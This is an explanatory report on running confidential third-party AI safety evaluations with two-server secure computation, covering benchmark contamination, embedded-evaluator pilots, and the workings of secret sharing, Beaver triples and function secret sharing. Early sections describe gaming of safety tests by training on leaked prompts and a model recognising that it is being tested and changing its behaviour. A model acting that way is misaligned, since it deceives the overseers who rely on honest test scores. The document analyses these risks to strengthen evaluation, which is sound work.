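# Two-server secure computation for third-party AI safety evaluations

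## What do developers and evaluators need to hide from each other?

In a third-party AI safety evaluation, an organisation tests an AI model that a different organisation built. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as in biology or hacking, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Two-server secure computation is a cryptographic method that could keep some of these tests confidential. Two computers controlled by different parties work out the model's score together, and neither can read the model or the test. The method is worth the added effort only if the developer and the evaluator both have something to hide and no simpler way to hide it.

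Suppose a public institute (the evaluator) has written a few hundred prompts about biological weapons, with expert answers to mark the replies against. It wants to know how much a company's newest model would help someone trying to build such a weapon. The company (the developer) will not release the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model together with its architecture (the plan of the network). The institute will not show the company its prompts because it wants them to remain held-out test data, meaning questions and answers kept from developers so that no model trains on them. The score depends on both secrets, so some machine has to combine them, and whoever runs an ordinary machine can read what is on it.

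### What a leak costs

A rival who copies a model's weights has the whole product. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. The developer cannot recall a leaked copy, and whoever holds it can train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the maker of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed to have trained the openly available model GPT-J further on data about malware. A leak would be more dangerous during tests of whether a model can help with weapons, because evaluators often want a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that they can find the upper limit of what it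 can do. Developers want to protect that version most.

The institute's prompts are dangerous because a reader can learn from expert questions and answers about weapons. A leak also spoils the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

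### How far leaked questions distort a score

Contamination is the leak of test questions into training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models with 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the whole gain disappeared and the models solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, because they had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

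Even one copy had a measurable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference solutions, and fitted a curve for how that improves with more computing power. Almost every model that had seen a single copy did better than the limit the curve gives for a model trained on clean data with unlimited computing power. That comparison depends on an extrapolation, and one copy barely changed the accuracy scores. The models are also tiny compared with current ones, and the team warns that the thresholds may shift with scale.

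*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger model, with 7 billion weights. Researchers took the finished model and trained one version further on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks (standard tests), 13,735 examples in all. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on the six benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. Adding a few thousand leaked examples therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

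Evidence about what developers have done is older and weaker. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They had another model paraphrase each problem, then checked whether the model under test predicted the original wording markedly better than the paraphrase. About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the benchmarks' training problems, which are published for that purpose. Signs of training on the test problems were rarer, though Qwen-1.8B could complete every sampled passage in 25 MATH test items. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, without saying that most of it concerned training problems.

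Evaluators have also carelessly exposed test data to developers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, or 42%, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on what users typed. This exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. The review did not count data sent through OpenAI's programming interface as leaked, because OpenAI's terms excluded that data from training. The figures measure exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the material went into training.

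None of these studies involved a weapons test, where the risk is probably a misleadingly low score, because a low score benefits the developer. Training on the institute's prompts could teach a model to refuse those particular prompts. If memorisation depends as much on exact wording as it did in Schaeffer's small models, the model might still answer a reworded request. This is an inference, and an experiment on refusals would be better evidence than the results on mathematics.

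### Who has to trust whom now

In most outside testing, the evaluator sends prompts to the developer's server through the developer's own interface. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release. The developer risks little by giving this kind of access, but it receives every prompt in readable form. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send. Bucknall and colleagues could not tell whether such promises cover outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps them. ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has two hidden test sets for this reason. Its makers ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set, which they accept may leak, and kept the fully private set away from commercial interfaces. Evaluators also have to trust the developer's claim that the model behind the interface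 is the one it will sell.

If the developer handed over the weights, the institute could run its prompts on its own machines and show them to nobody, but the developer would then depend on the institute's security. Hurel and colleagues, in work that Google funded, recall that after Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary and that weights need protection. Trask and colleagues, a group from Google, the nonprofit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

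Both sides could instead give their secrets to a neutral intermediary that runs the test and reports the score. This needs no new technology, but both sides must consider the intermediary honest, unbiased and secure, and a thief could find all their secrets in one place. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers may resist giving up control over the process. A secure enclave can take the intermediary's place. It is an area of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it is running. Both sides must then trust the chip's manufacturer and the company that houses the machine, which together could defeat the protection. Trask and colleagues have piloted this approach with a Google model.

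*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described testing on the developer's premises as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By autumn 2026 two developers were doing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

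In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about these redactions.

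OpenAI followed with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both judged the pilot to be well short of that, although Mowshowitz welcomed it and thought the four groups well chosen.

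With embedded staff, the developer trusts the staff with confidential material, the staff trust the developer to show them what matters, and the public trusts conclusions whose evidence it may never read. The arrangement does little to keep the institute's prompts secret, because the developer can read any test run on its own equipment.

### Is mutual privacy necessary?

Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, $P_M$, and what the evaluator requires from the owner, $R_E$, so that $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's secrets, $P_E$, also overlap with the owner's requirements, $R_M$, so that $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. The information in these sets includes assurances. For example, an owner has no direct need to read test questions, but it may want proof that the evaluator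 is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that proof is to watch the incoming prompts.

They argue from this that outside evaluation of closed models cannot be effective until both sides have privacy, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy. Their evidence for the neglect is good. They reviewed the proposals for secure auditing that existed by early 2025 and found that almost all protected the model, while several required the developer to see or approve the audit. They attribute the imbalance to bargaining power, because evaluations are voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part.

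Many evaluators, however, complain of too little access rather than too little secrecy. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 British government paper that found evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case for more access. It argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a list of prompts cannot test those procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

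Keeping a test secret prevents others from judging its quality, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators instead. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to help evaluators. After a 2023 audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer most of that help by giving evaluators more information about the model, and that independence is worthwhile even if evaluators rediscover some known facts.

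On the evidence of autumn 2026, "necessary" is too strong. Redaction weakened METR's published report, and hiding METR's test questions from Anthropic would not have prevented it. The argument does hold for a narrower class of evaluation, in which the questions are fixed and would lose their value or do harm if leaked, and the evaluator needs only a score. This class includes the institute's weapons test and tests in other specialised or classified fields. The Frontier Model Forum itself says outside assessors may be particularly helpful in such fields, because developers may lack the data or expertise.

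In such a test, the institute can measure the model's answers without inspecting its weights, and the company can learn how its model did without seeing the questions. They can do this with secure two-party computation, a protocol that lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In the two-server form, each server works on random-looking numbers that reveal nothing by themselves, so no single machine holds a readable copy of both the weights and the prompts.

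This still requires trust, and cryptographers specify what kind. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from everything it sees, like a developer that answers every prompt correctly but secretly keeps a copy. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false numbers or substituting a safer model. Non-collusion is the assumption that named parties do not pool what they hold. Two-server schemes depend on it because anyone who combines the two servers' numbers can recover the secrets. The fastest schemes also use a dealer, a third party that generates random numbers for both servers before the test begins and must keep them secret, except to give each server its own portion. If the company ran one server and the institute the other, each would have its own secret to protect, but they would still have to agree on a dealer that neither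 suspects of helping the other.

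## How can two servers run a model on data neither can read?

A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, and running it mostly involves multiplying those numbers by weights and adding up the results. Two servers can therefore run the company's model on the institute's prompts without reading either, if they can add and multiply numbers that neither can read. Secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts, lets them add such numbers without exchanging messages. To multiply, they need one exchange of messages and some random numbers that the dealer prepares beforehand.

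### Splitting numbers into shares

The method uses whole numbers modulo $2^n$, so counting returns to zero after $2^n - 1$. Many systems use $n = 64$ because ordinary processors work directly with 64-bit whole numbers. The examples below use $n = 6$, so their arithmetic is modulo 64.

To share a weight $w$, its owner picks a random number $w_0$, with all $2^n$ values equally likely, and computes $w_1 = w - w_0 \bmod 2^n$. Server 0 gets $w_0$ and server 1 gets $w_1$. For example, if $n = 6$, the weight is 7 and the random number is 50, the other share is $7 - 50 = -43$, which is 21 modulo 64. Adding the shares gives 71, which is 7 modulo 64.

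Server 0's share reveals nothing about the weight, because the owner had a 1 in 64 chance of picking 50 whatever the weight was. Server 1's share reveals nothing either, because for every possible weight exactly one random number gives a share of 21. The wrapping is necessary because if the owner just added a random number from 0 to 63 to the weight, a total of 70 would show that the weight was at least 7.

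With truly random numbers, someone who has only one share could not read the data, however much computing power they had. In practice, programs generate a long stream of numbers from a short random seed. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library from Facebook that does this. The guarantee then also depends on nobody being able to tell these numbers from truly random ones.

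The servers can add two secrets without communicating. Suppose the institute splits a test value $x = 5$ into 30 and 39. Server 0 adds its two shares, $50 + 30 = 80$, which is 16 modulo 64, and server 1 gets $21 + 39 = 60$. These are shares of the correct sum, 12, because $16 + 60 = 76$, which is 12 modulo 64. To multiply a secret by a public number, each server multiplies its own share by that number. To add a public number to a secret, only one server adds it to its share.

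### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two secrets is harder. Written out in shares, the product is

$$wx = w_0x_0 + w_0x_1 + w_1x_0 + w_1x_1.$$

Server 0 can compute the first term and server 1 the last, but each middle term combines numbers held on different servers. If one server sent its share to the other, the receiving server would have both shares and could read the secret.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a way round this in 1991. A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$. In CrypTen, a dealer makes the triples and gives each server one share of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each server then subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $w$, and its share of $b$ from its share of $x$, and sends the two results to the other. By adding what they sent, both servers obtain

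$$d = w - a, \qquad e = x - b.$$

Cryptographers call this step "opening" $d$ and $e$. Since $w = a + d$ and $x = b + e$, the product is

$$wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.$$

Both servers now know $d$ and $e$, and they hold shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each server can therefore compute its share of the right-hand side alone, using only additions and multiplications by public numbers. Only one of them adds $de$, since otherwise it would be counted twice. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) writes out the same calculation for a user and a model provider.

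In the example, the dealer picks $a = 11$ and $b = 20$. Their product is 220, so $c = 28$ modulo 64.

| | Server 0 | Server 1 | Sum modulo 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Test value $x$ | 30 | 39 | 5 |
| $a$ | 40 | 35 | 11 |
| $b$ | 58 | 26 | 20 |
| $c$ | 45 | 47 | 28 |
| $d = w - a$, opened | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| $e = x - b$, opened | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Product $wx$ | 41 | 58 | 35 |

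Server 0 computes its share of the product as $45 + 60 \cdot 58 + 49 \cdot 40 + 60 \cdot 49 = 8425$, which is 41 modulo 64. Server 1 leaves out the last term and gets $47 + 60 \cdot 26 + 49 \cdot 35 = 3322$, which is 58 modulo 64. The shares add up to 99, which wraps to 35, the product of 7 and 5.

Opening $d = 60$ does not reveal the weight, because neither server has the whole of $a$. The weight is 7 if $a$ is 11, 8 if $a$ is 12, and so on through all 64 possibilities. Each $a$ can safely hide only one weight. If the servers hid a second weight, 9, behind the same $a$, they would open 62, and the difference between 62 and 60 would show that the second weight was larger by 2. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids such reuse in its system for this reason.

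The dealer can make triples before anyone knows the weights or the prompts, since $a$ and $b$ don't depend on either. Systems therefore have a preprocessing phase, in which the servers receive their random numbers, and an online phase, in which they use them. Each online multiplication takes one round, in which each server sends a message and waits for the other's.

### From one product to a whole model

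A layer of a model multiplies a matrix of weights $W$ by a matrix of values $X$. The servers could use a separate triple for each of the small products inside, but it is much cheaper to use a triple of matrices, with random $A$ and $B$ and $C = AB$. They open $D = W - A$ and $E = X - B$ and compute

$$WX = C + DB + AE + DE.$$

The derivation is the same as before, except that the order of the factors now matters. Take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a prompt of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), each represented by 4,096 numbers. Using a separate triple for each multiplication would require the servers to open about 3.4 billion numbers, while a matrix triple requires about 17 million. The servers can send all these numbers in one round. *VeilTune* (2026), which describes a system for training private additions to public language models, points out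 that the number of rounds therefore depends on how many steps follow one another and hardly at all on how wide each layer is.

Graphics processors, the chips that normally run language models, have fast matrix routines for floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every 64-bit whole number exactly. Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021) solved this in *CRYPTGPU*, a three-server system, by splitting each number into 16-bit pieces small enough to multiply exactly. CrypTen adopted the method. Multiplying two numbers of four pieces each gives sixteen products, but six are multiples of $2^{64}$, which equal zero in 64-bit arithmetic, so the processor computes only the other ten.

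A model begins by looking up a row of weights for each token, but a server without access to the token cannot select the row directly. *Curl* (Santos, Mouris and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn the lookup into a multiplication. The prompt's owner represents each token as a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1, and splits that list into secret shares for the two servers. Multiplying the list by the table of weights gives the right row. Because the list is long, *Curl* also describes a version in which the dealer supplies a random list and the servers shift it into position.

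Between matrix products, a model applies functions that additions and multiplications cannot reproduce exactly. One is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A server holding a share of 50 cannot tell whether the secret is negative. CrypTen's servers convert their shares of the number into shares of its binary digits, extract the digit that gives the sign, and convert their shares of that digit back to the original form so that they can multiply by it. In MPCFormer's measurements, one such comparison took seven rounds of communication. Function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number, reduces this communication.

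### Fractions and rescaling

Most weights are fractions, so the servers use fixed-point arithmetic to write them as whole numbers. They multiply every value by $2^f$ and round down. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a system that has run language models with up to 13 billion weights, uses $f = 12$, so a weight of 0.0173 becomes 70. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, as when $-4$ became 60 above.

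Each multiplication applies the factor $2^f$ twice. With $f = 2$, and with all 64 values counted as positive for simplicity, the 7 and 5 of the example stand for 1.75 and 1.25. Their product, 35, has a factor of 16 and correctly stands for $35/16 = 2.1875$, but every other number in the system has a factor of 4. The servers therefore have to divide by 4 and drop the remainder, which leaves 8, or 2.0. Real systems lose far less precision because $f$ is larger. If the servers skipped this step and multiplied by 5 again, they would get 175, which wraps to 47, and the answer would be lost. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a survey of rescaling methods, explains that without rescaling, the fractional part doubles in length with each product and soon leaves no room for the whole part. In a matrix product, the servers rescale each entry of the result once, after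 the additions.

Dividing a shared number is awkward because neither server can tell whether the shares wrap round when added. The method with the least overhead, which dates from 2017, does not account for wrapping. Server 0 divides its share by $2^f$ and drops the remainder. Server 1 negates its share, does the same division, and negates the result. In the example, server 0 turns 41 into 10, and server 1 turns 58, which represents $-6$, into $-1$. The sum is 9, whereas exact division gives 8, but an error of one in the last place is usually harmless.

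But 35 could also have been split into 10 and 25. The same steps then give 2 and $-9$, which add up to $-7$, or 57. For a positive number, this large error happens whenever the shares add up to the secret without wrapping. That is true for 36 of the 64 ways to split 35, because 35 is more than half of the range. In a 64-bit system, values are normally tiny compared with the range, so this error is unlikely. According to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), if the value before division has an absolute value below $2^k$, the probability of a large error is at most $2^{k+1-64}$.

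A language model performs so many rescaling divisions that even rare failures occur. Santos and colleagues estimated that 1 in 65,536 rescalings fails for products of up to 48 bits in a 64-bit system. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, needs more than a million rescalings to process 64 tokens, so they expected about 16 large errors per run. In 30 trials of $2^{20}$ CrypTen rescalings, they counted an average of 15.83 errors per trial. *VeilTune*, published in November 2026, still uses the method that causes these errors and includes measures to tolerate them, though each error shifts a result by about four billion. In a safety test, such errors could change the model's answers, and the institute's scores would then not describe the company's model. Exact methods avoid these errors but require the servers to exchange messages for every rescaling.

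### What "secure" means

Suppose a semi-honest server records every number it receives. The protocol is secure if a program, called a simulator, could use only the server's own input and output to produce a fake record that nobody with realistic computing power could tell from the real one. Whoever runs the server then learns nothing from the real record beyond that input and output, because they could have made an equivalent record themselves.

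In the multiplication above, suppose the institute runs server 1 and supplied the 5. Server 1 receives a share of the weight (21), shares of the triple (35, 26 and 47) and two messages from server 0 during the opening (10 and 36). These six numbers are random and independent of each other, so the simulator draws six random numbers. If the servers then reveal the product to the institute, server 1 also receives server 0's share, 41. The simulator can compute that share too, because it has the output, 35, and can compute server 1's share, 58, from the numbers it has already drawn.

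The low-overhead rescaling method fails this test. Gupta and colleagues call it insecure, citing a 2023 paper by Yun Li and colleagues, and name CrypTen among the systems that use it. Santos and colleagues explain that the standard definition of random rounding hides whether a result was rounded up or down, but in the protocols at issue, the last digits of the secret and the numbers the protocol reveals determine the direction. A simulator does not have those digits, so it cannot produce a record that matches the rounding.

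Santos and colleagues replied by changing the definition so that the servers also learn a random cut-off point that decides the rounding. They argue that this reveals no more than random rounding already does. They proved that one existing protocol meets the new definition, and wrote that several others do after adjustments for their errors. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe this as showing that all earlier schemes can be proven secure, which is more than the theorem establishes. The dispute is about what a proof can guarantee, and a gap in a proof is much less serious than a working method of stealing weights. Still, two organisations that use cryptography because they distrust each other have little reason to accept the gap. Sigma rescales exactly and is still more than ten times faster than CrypTen overall because it saves so much time elsewhere.

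This kind of security does not limit what the output reveals. In the example, the institute knows its own number, 5, and the product, 35, so it can work out that the weight is 7 even though the protocol leaked nothing. A score summarising hundreds of answers from a model with billions of weights reveals far less. Gupta and colleagues treat reconstructing weights from a model's answers as a separate problem, and wrote in 2024 that such attacks were known only for very simple networks. Tan and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, for cases where an exact result would reveal too much.

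The definition also assumes the function is public. Both servers run the same sequence of operations, so their operators can see how many layers the model has and how large its matrices are. They can also see how long each prompt is, unless the institute pads its prompts to a standard length. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the architecture as public. A company that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose much of it to take part.

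Finally, the guarantee covers a single semi-honest server, and it does not extend to collusion or cheating.

### Who runs the servers

The arithmetic is the same whoever runs the servers. In the direct arrangement, the developer runs one server and the evaluator runs the other. MPCFormer describes this arrangement between a company that owns a model and a customer who wants private answers from it. In the outsourced arrangement, the developer and the evaluator split their secrets and send the shares to two servers run by outside operators. Santos and colleagues, who mainly discuss the direct arrangement, note that both sides may prefer to outsource so that they don't have to take part in the computation. Tan and colleagues describe a three-server version run by independent cloud companies.

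| | Direct arrangement | Outsourced arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Readable weights; one share of the test | Readable weights |
| Evaluator | Readable test; one share of the weights | Readable test |
| Outside operators | None | Each holds one share of the weights and one share of the test |
| Dealer | The random numbers; no shares of the weights or test | The random numbers; no shares of the weights or test |

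The phrase "two non-colluding servers" normally refers to the outsourced arrangement. Ma and colleagues, for example, use it for a setting where a client sends shares of its input to two servers. By default, their system hides only the client's input and lets both servers read the weights, so a system described this way does not necessarily protect the model.

The two arrangements also require trust in different people. In the direct arrangement, the company and the institute each have a secret to protect, whereas outside operators have none of their own.

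## What does function secret sharing add, and what does the dealer supply?

Two servers can compute a matrix product in one round, however large the matrices are. The functions a model applies between matrix products take the servers much longer, though an ordinary computer evaluates them quickly. An activation function, such as ReLU or the smoother GeLU, transforms each number separately. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size by dividing it by a square root.

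None of these functions is a short sum of products. The servers have to either work on the binary digits of each secret, as CrypTen does for ReLU, or approximate the function with many multiplications in a row. Both methods make them wait repeatedly for each other's messages. When Gupta and colleagues timed CrypTen on GPT-2, GeLU, softmax and normalisation took 15.3 of the model's 20.5 seconds. Larger models apply these functions many more times. To process 128 tokens, Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, applies its activation function 45 million times and softmax to 131,072 lists.

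An older technique, the garbled circuit, needs only two rounds. One server encrypts a logic circuit and the other evaluates it, using a separate cryptographic key for each binary digit of the input. *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes 16,384 bits of online messages for a single 64-bit number. With function secret sharing (FSS), each server sends 64 bits in one round.

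### Splitting a function

The cryptographers Elette Boyle, Niv Gilboa and Yuval Ishai introduced FSS in 2015. As Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai define it in *Function Secret Sharing* (2020), a scheme consists of two algorithms. Gen takes a function $f$ and produces two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$. Eval takes one key and an input $x$ and produces one share of the answer. The scheme is correct if, for every $x$,

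$$\text{Eval}(0, k_0, x) + \text{Eval}(1, k_1, x) = f(x).$$

A function secret sharing scheme is secret if a simulator given only the kind of function and the sizes of its inputs and outputs can produce a fake key that is indistinguishable from a real one. The one key a server holds may therefore reveal that the function is a comparison on 64-bit numbers, but it reveals nothing about the threshold.

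In this definition the function is secret and both servers know the input, whereas in a safety test a function such as ReLU is public and its inputs are secret.

### Computing on masked values

In *Secure Computation with Preprocessing via Function Secret Sharing*, Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai (2019) showed how to turn computation on secret inputs into evaluation of secret functions on public inputs. The dealer picks a random mask for every number in the computation, and the servers see each number only with its mask added. The function that maps one masked value to the next depends on the masks, so it must stay secret, but its input is a masked value that both servers can see.

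Let $g$ be a gate, meaning one step of the computation, such as a single ReLU. If the dealer has picked the mask $r_{in}$ for its input and $r_{out}$ for its output, it makes a pair of FSS keys for the shifted function

$$g^{[r_{in},\,r_{out}]}(\hat{x}) = g(\hat{x} - r_{in}) + r_{out}.$$

During the test, both servers hold the masked value $\hat{x} = x + r_{in}$. Each server evaluates its own key at $\hat{x}$ and sends the result to the other server. The two results add up to $g(x) + r_{out}$, which is the masked input of the next gate.

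Take one ReLU with arithmetic modulo 16, where 8 to 15 stand for $-8$ to $-1$. The secret is $x = -3$, stored as 13. The dealer has picked 9 as the input mask, so the servers see $13 + 9 = 22$, which is 6. The output mask is 4. The dealer's keys are for this function:

| Masked input | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 7 | −8 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
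| Masked output | 11 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

At the masked input 6, server 0's key gives 11 and server 1's key gives 9. The servers exchange these numbers and add them to get 20, which is 4 modulo 16. Subtracting the output mask would give 0, the correct ReLU output for a negative input, but neither server knows that mask. Depending on the masks, the 6 could have come from any of the 16 possible inputs and the 4 from any possible output, so the servers cannot determine whether the ReLU replaced its input with zero.

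### What the dealer sends

The same method covers multiplication. If the servers hold two masked values $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ with masks $r$ and $s$, the shifted product is

$$(\hat{x} - r)(\hat{y} - s) + r_{out} = \hat{x}\hat{y} - r\hat{y} - s\hat{x} + rs + r_{out}.$$

The servers know $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$, so they need only shares of $r$, $s$ and $rs + r_{out}$. Boyle and colleagues point out that these shares are essentially a Beaver triple. A system can therefore run a whole model on masked values, using matrix triples for the large products and FSS keys for everything else.

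In the direct arrangement, the dealer supplies the following:

| Part of the computation | What the dealer makes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A mask for each weight | The developer |
| Test prompts | A mask for each number | The evaluator |
| Intermediate values | A mask for each value | Nobody; the dealer builds it into the keys |
| Multiplications | Shares of the masks and their products | Each server gets one share |
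| Comparisons and table lookups | A pair of FSS keys | Each server gets one key |
| Final score | Its mask | Whoever is entitled to the score |

The developer adds the masks to its weights and sends the results to the evaluator's server, and the evaluator does the same with its prompts. The dealer never receives a weight or a prompt, but it needs to know the model's architecture and the length of the prompts in advance, because the output mask of each gate has to match the input mask of the next. Boyle and colleagues also describe a version in which the dealer makes keys for separate gates without knowing how the gates will be connected. The servers then have to send a number for every connection between gates, so a value that feeds three gates requires three messages instead of one.

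As with Beaver triples, each mask can hide only one value. If a mask hid two, the servers could subtract the masked values and learn the difference between the secrets. An FSS key has its masks built in, so using it for a second value would leak the difference in the same way. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore call the keys one-time in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*. The security proof in the 2019 paper also relies on this rule, because each masked value looks random to a server only because its mask appears in no other message. One value can still feed several gates under the same mask, since the servers open it only once.

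The dealer must therefore make new keys for every activation of every token in every prompt, and for every repeat of the test. Boyle and colleagues identify key size as the method's main bottleneck.

### Short keys from a tree of seeds

The simplest way to split a function is to write out its table and split every entry into two shares. That would work for the 16 entries of the ReLU above, but a table for 64-bit numbers would have about 18 billion billion entries.

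Practical FSS keys start from the simplest nonzero function, the point function, which returns a chosen value $\beta$ at one secret input $\alpha$ and zero at all others. An FSS scheme for point functions is called a distributed point function. An early use was letting someone fetch a record from a database held on two servers without either server learning which record.

Boyle and colleagues build the keys from a binary tree with one level for each binary digit of the input and one leaf for each possible input. To reach an input's leaf, a server reads the input's digits from left to right, going left at a 0 and right at a 1. At each node it visits, the server computes a label made up of a seed (a random-looking string of about 128 bits) and a control bit. A pseudorandom generator, in practice the standard cipher AES, expands each seed into labels for the two nodes below.

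The dealer arranges the keys so that the two servers' labels follow a rule:

- At every node on the path to $\alpha$, the servers' seeds look unrelated and their control bits differ.
- At every other node, the servers' labels are identical.

The dealer starts the tree by giving each server an independent seed, with control bit 0 for one server and 1 for the other. Once an input's path diverges from the path to $\alpha$, the servers' labels stay identical, because identical seeds expand into identical labels. Identical labels cancel, so the servers' outputs add up to zero at every leaf except $\alpha$.

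The difficulty is at the point of departure. Below a node on the path to $\alpha$, the servers' labels differ on both sides, and the dealer has to make them agree on the side that leads away from $\alpha$. It does this with a correction word, one for each level, which is the same in both keys. The main part of the word is

$$s_{CW} = s_0 \oplus s_1,$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the two servers' seeds on the side leading away, and $\oplus$ compares two strings digit by digit, giving 1 wherever they differ. Two further bits correct the control bits. A server applies the correction word only if its own control bit is 1. On the path to $\alpha$, exactly one server does so, which makes the seeds on the side leading away equal and leaves those on the other side looking unrelated. Elsewhere, both servers apply it or neither does, and their labels stay identical. A final correction at the leaf turns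 the remaining difference into $\beta$.

A key consists of one seed, the correction words and the final correction. With seeds of $\lambda$ bits, inputs of $n$ bits and outputs of $m$ bits, its length is

$$n(\lambda + 2) + \lambda + m$$

bits. One more digit in the input doubles the table but adds only one correction word to the key. For a 64-bit input and a one-bit output, a key takes about a kilobyte.

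This compression weakens the guarantee slightly, because an FSS key hides its function only as long as nobody can break the generator. Boyle and colleagues proved in the 2019 paper that any protocol that tests two secret numbers for equality with as little online communication as theirs must rely on a computational assumption of this kind.

### From points to comparisons

A key for a single point is also enough for a comparison. Suppose $\alpha = 7$ in a tree with three levels, and the servers are checking whether 1 is smaller than $\alpha$. In binary, 1 is 001, so they go left, left and right. At the first step they pass a branch on their right that holds the leaves 4 to 7, and at the second they pass one that holds 2 and 3. Together, these branches hold every number greater than 1. Because $\alpha$ is in the first branch, the servers' control bits differ at the top of that branch and agree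 at the top of the second. Each server combines its own two control bits with $\oplus$, and the results are shares of 1, meaning yes. If $\alpha$ had been 0 or 1, the control bits would have agreed at both branches, and the results would have been shares of 0.

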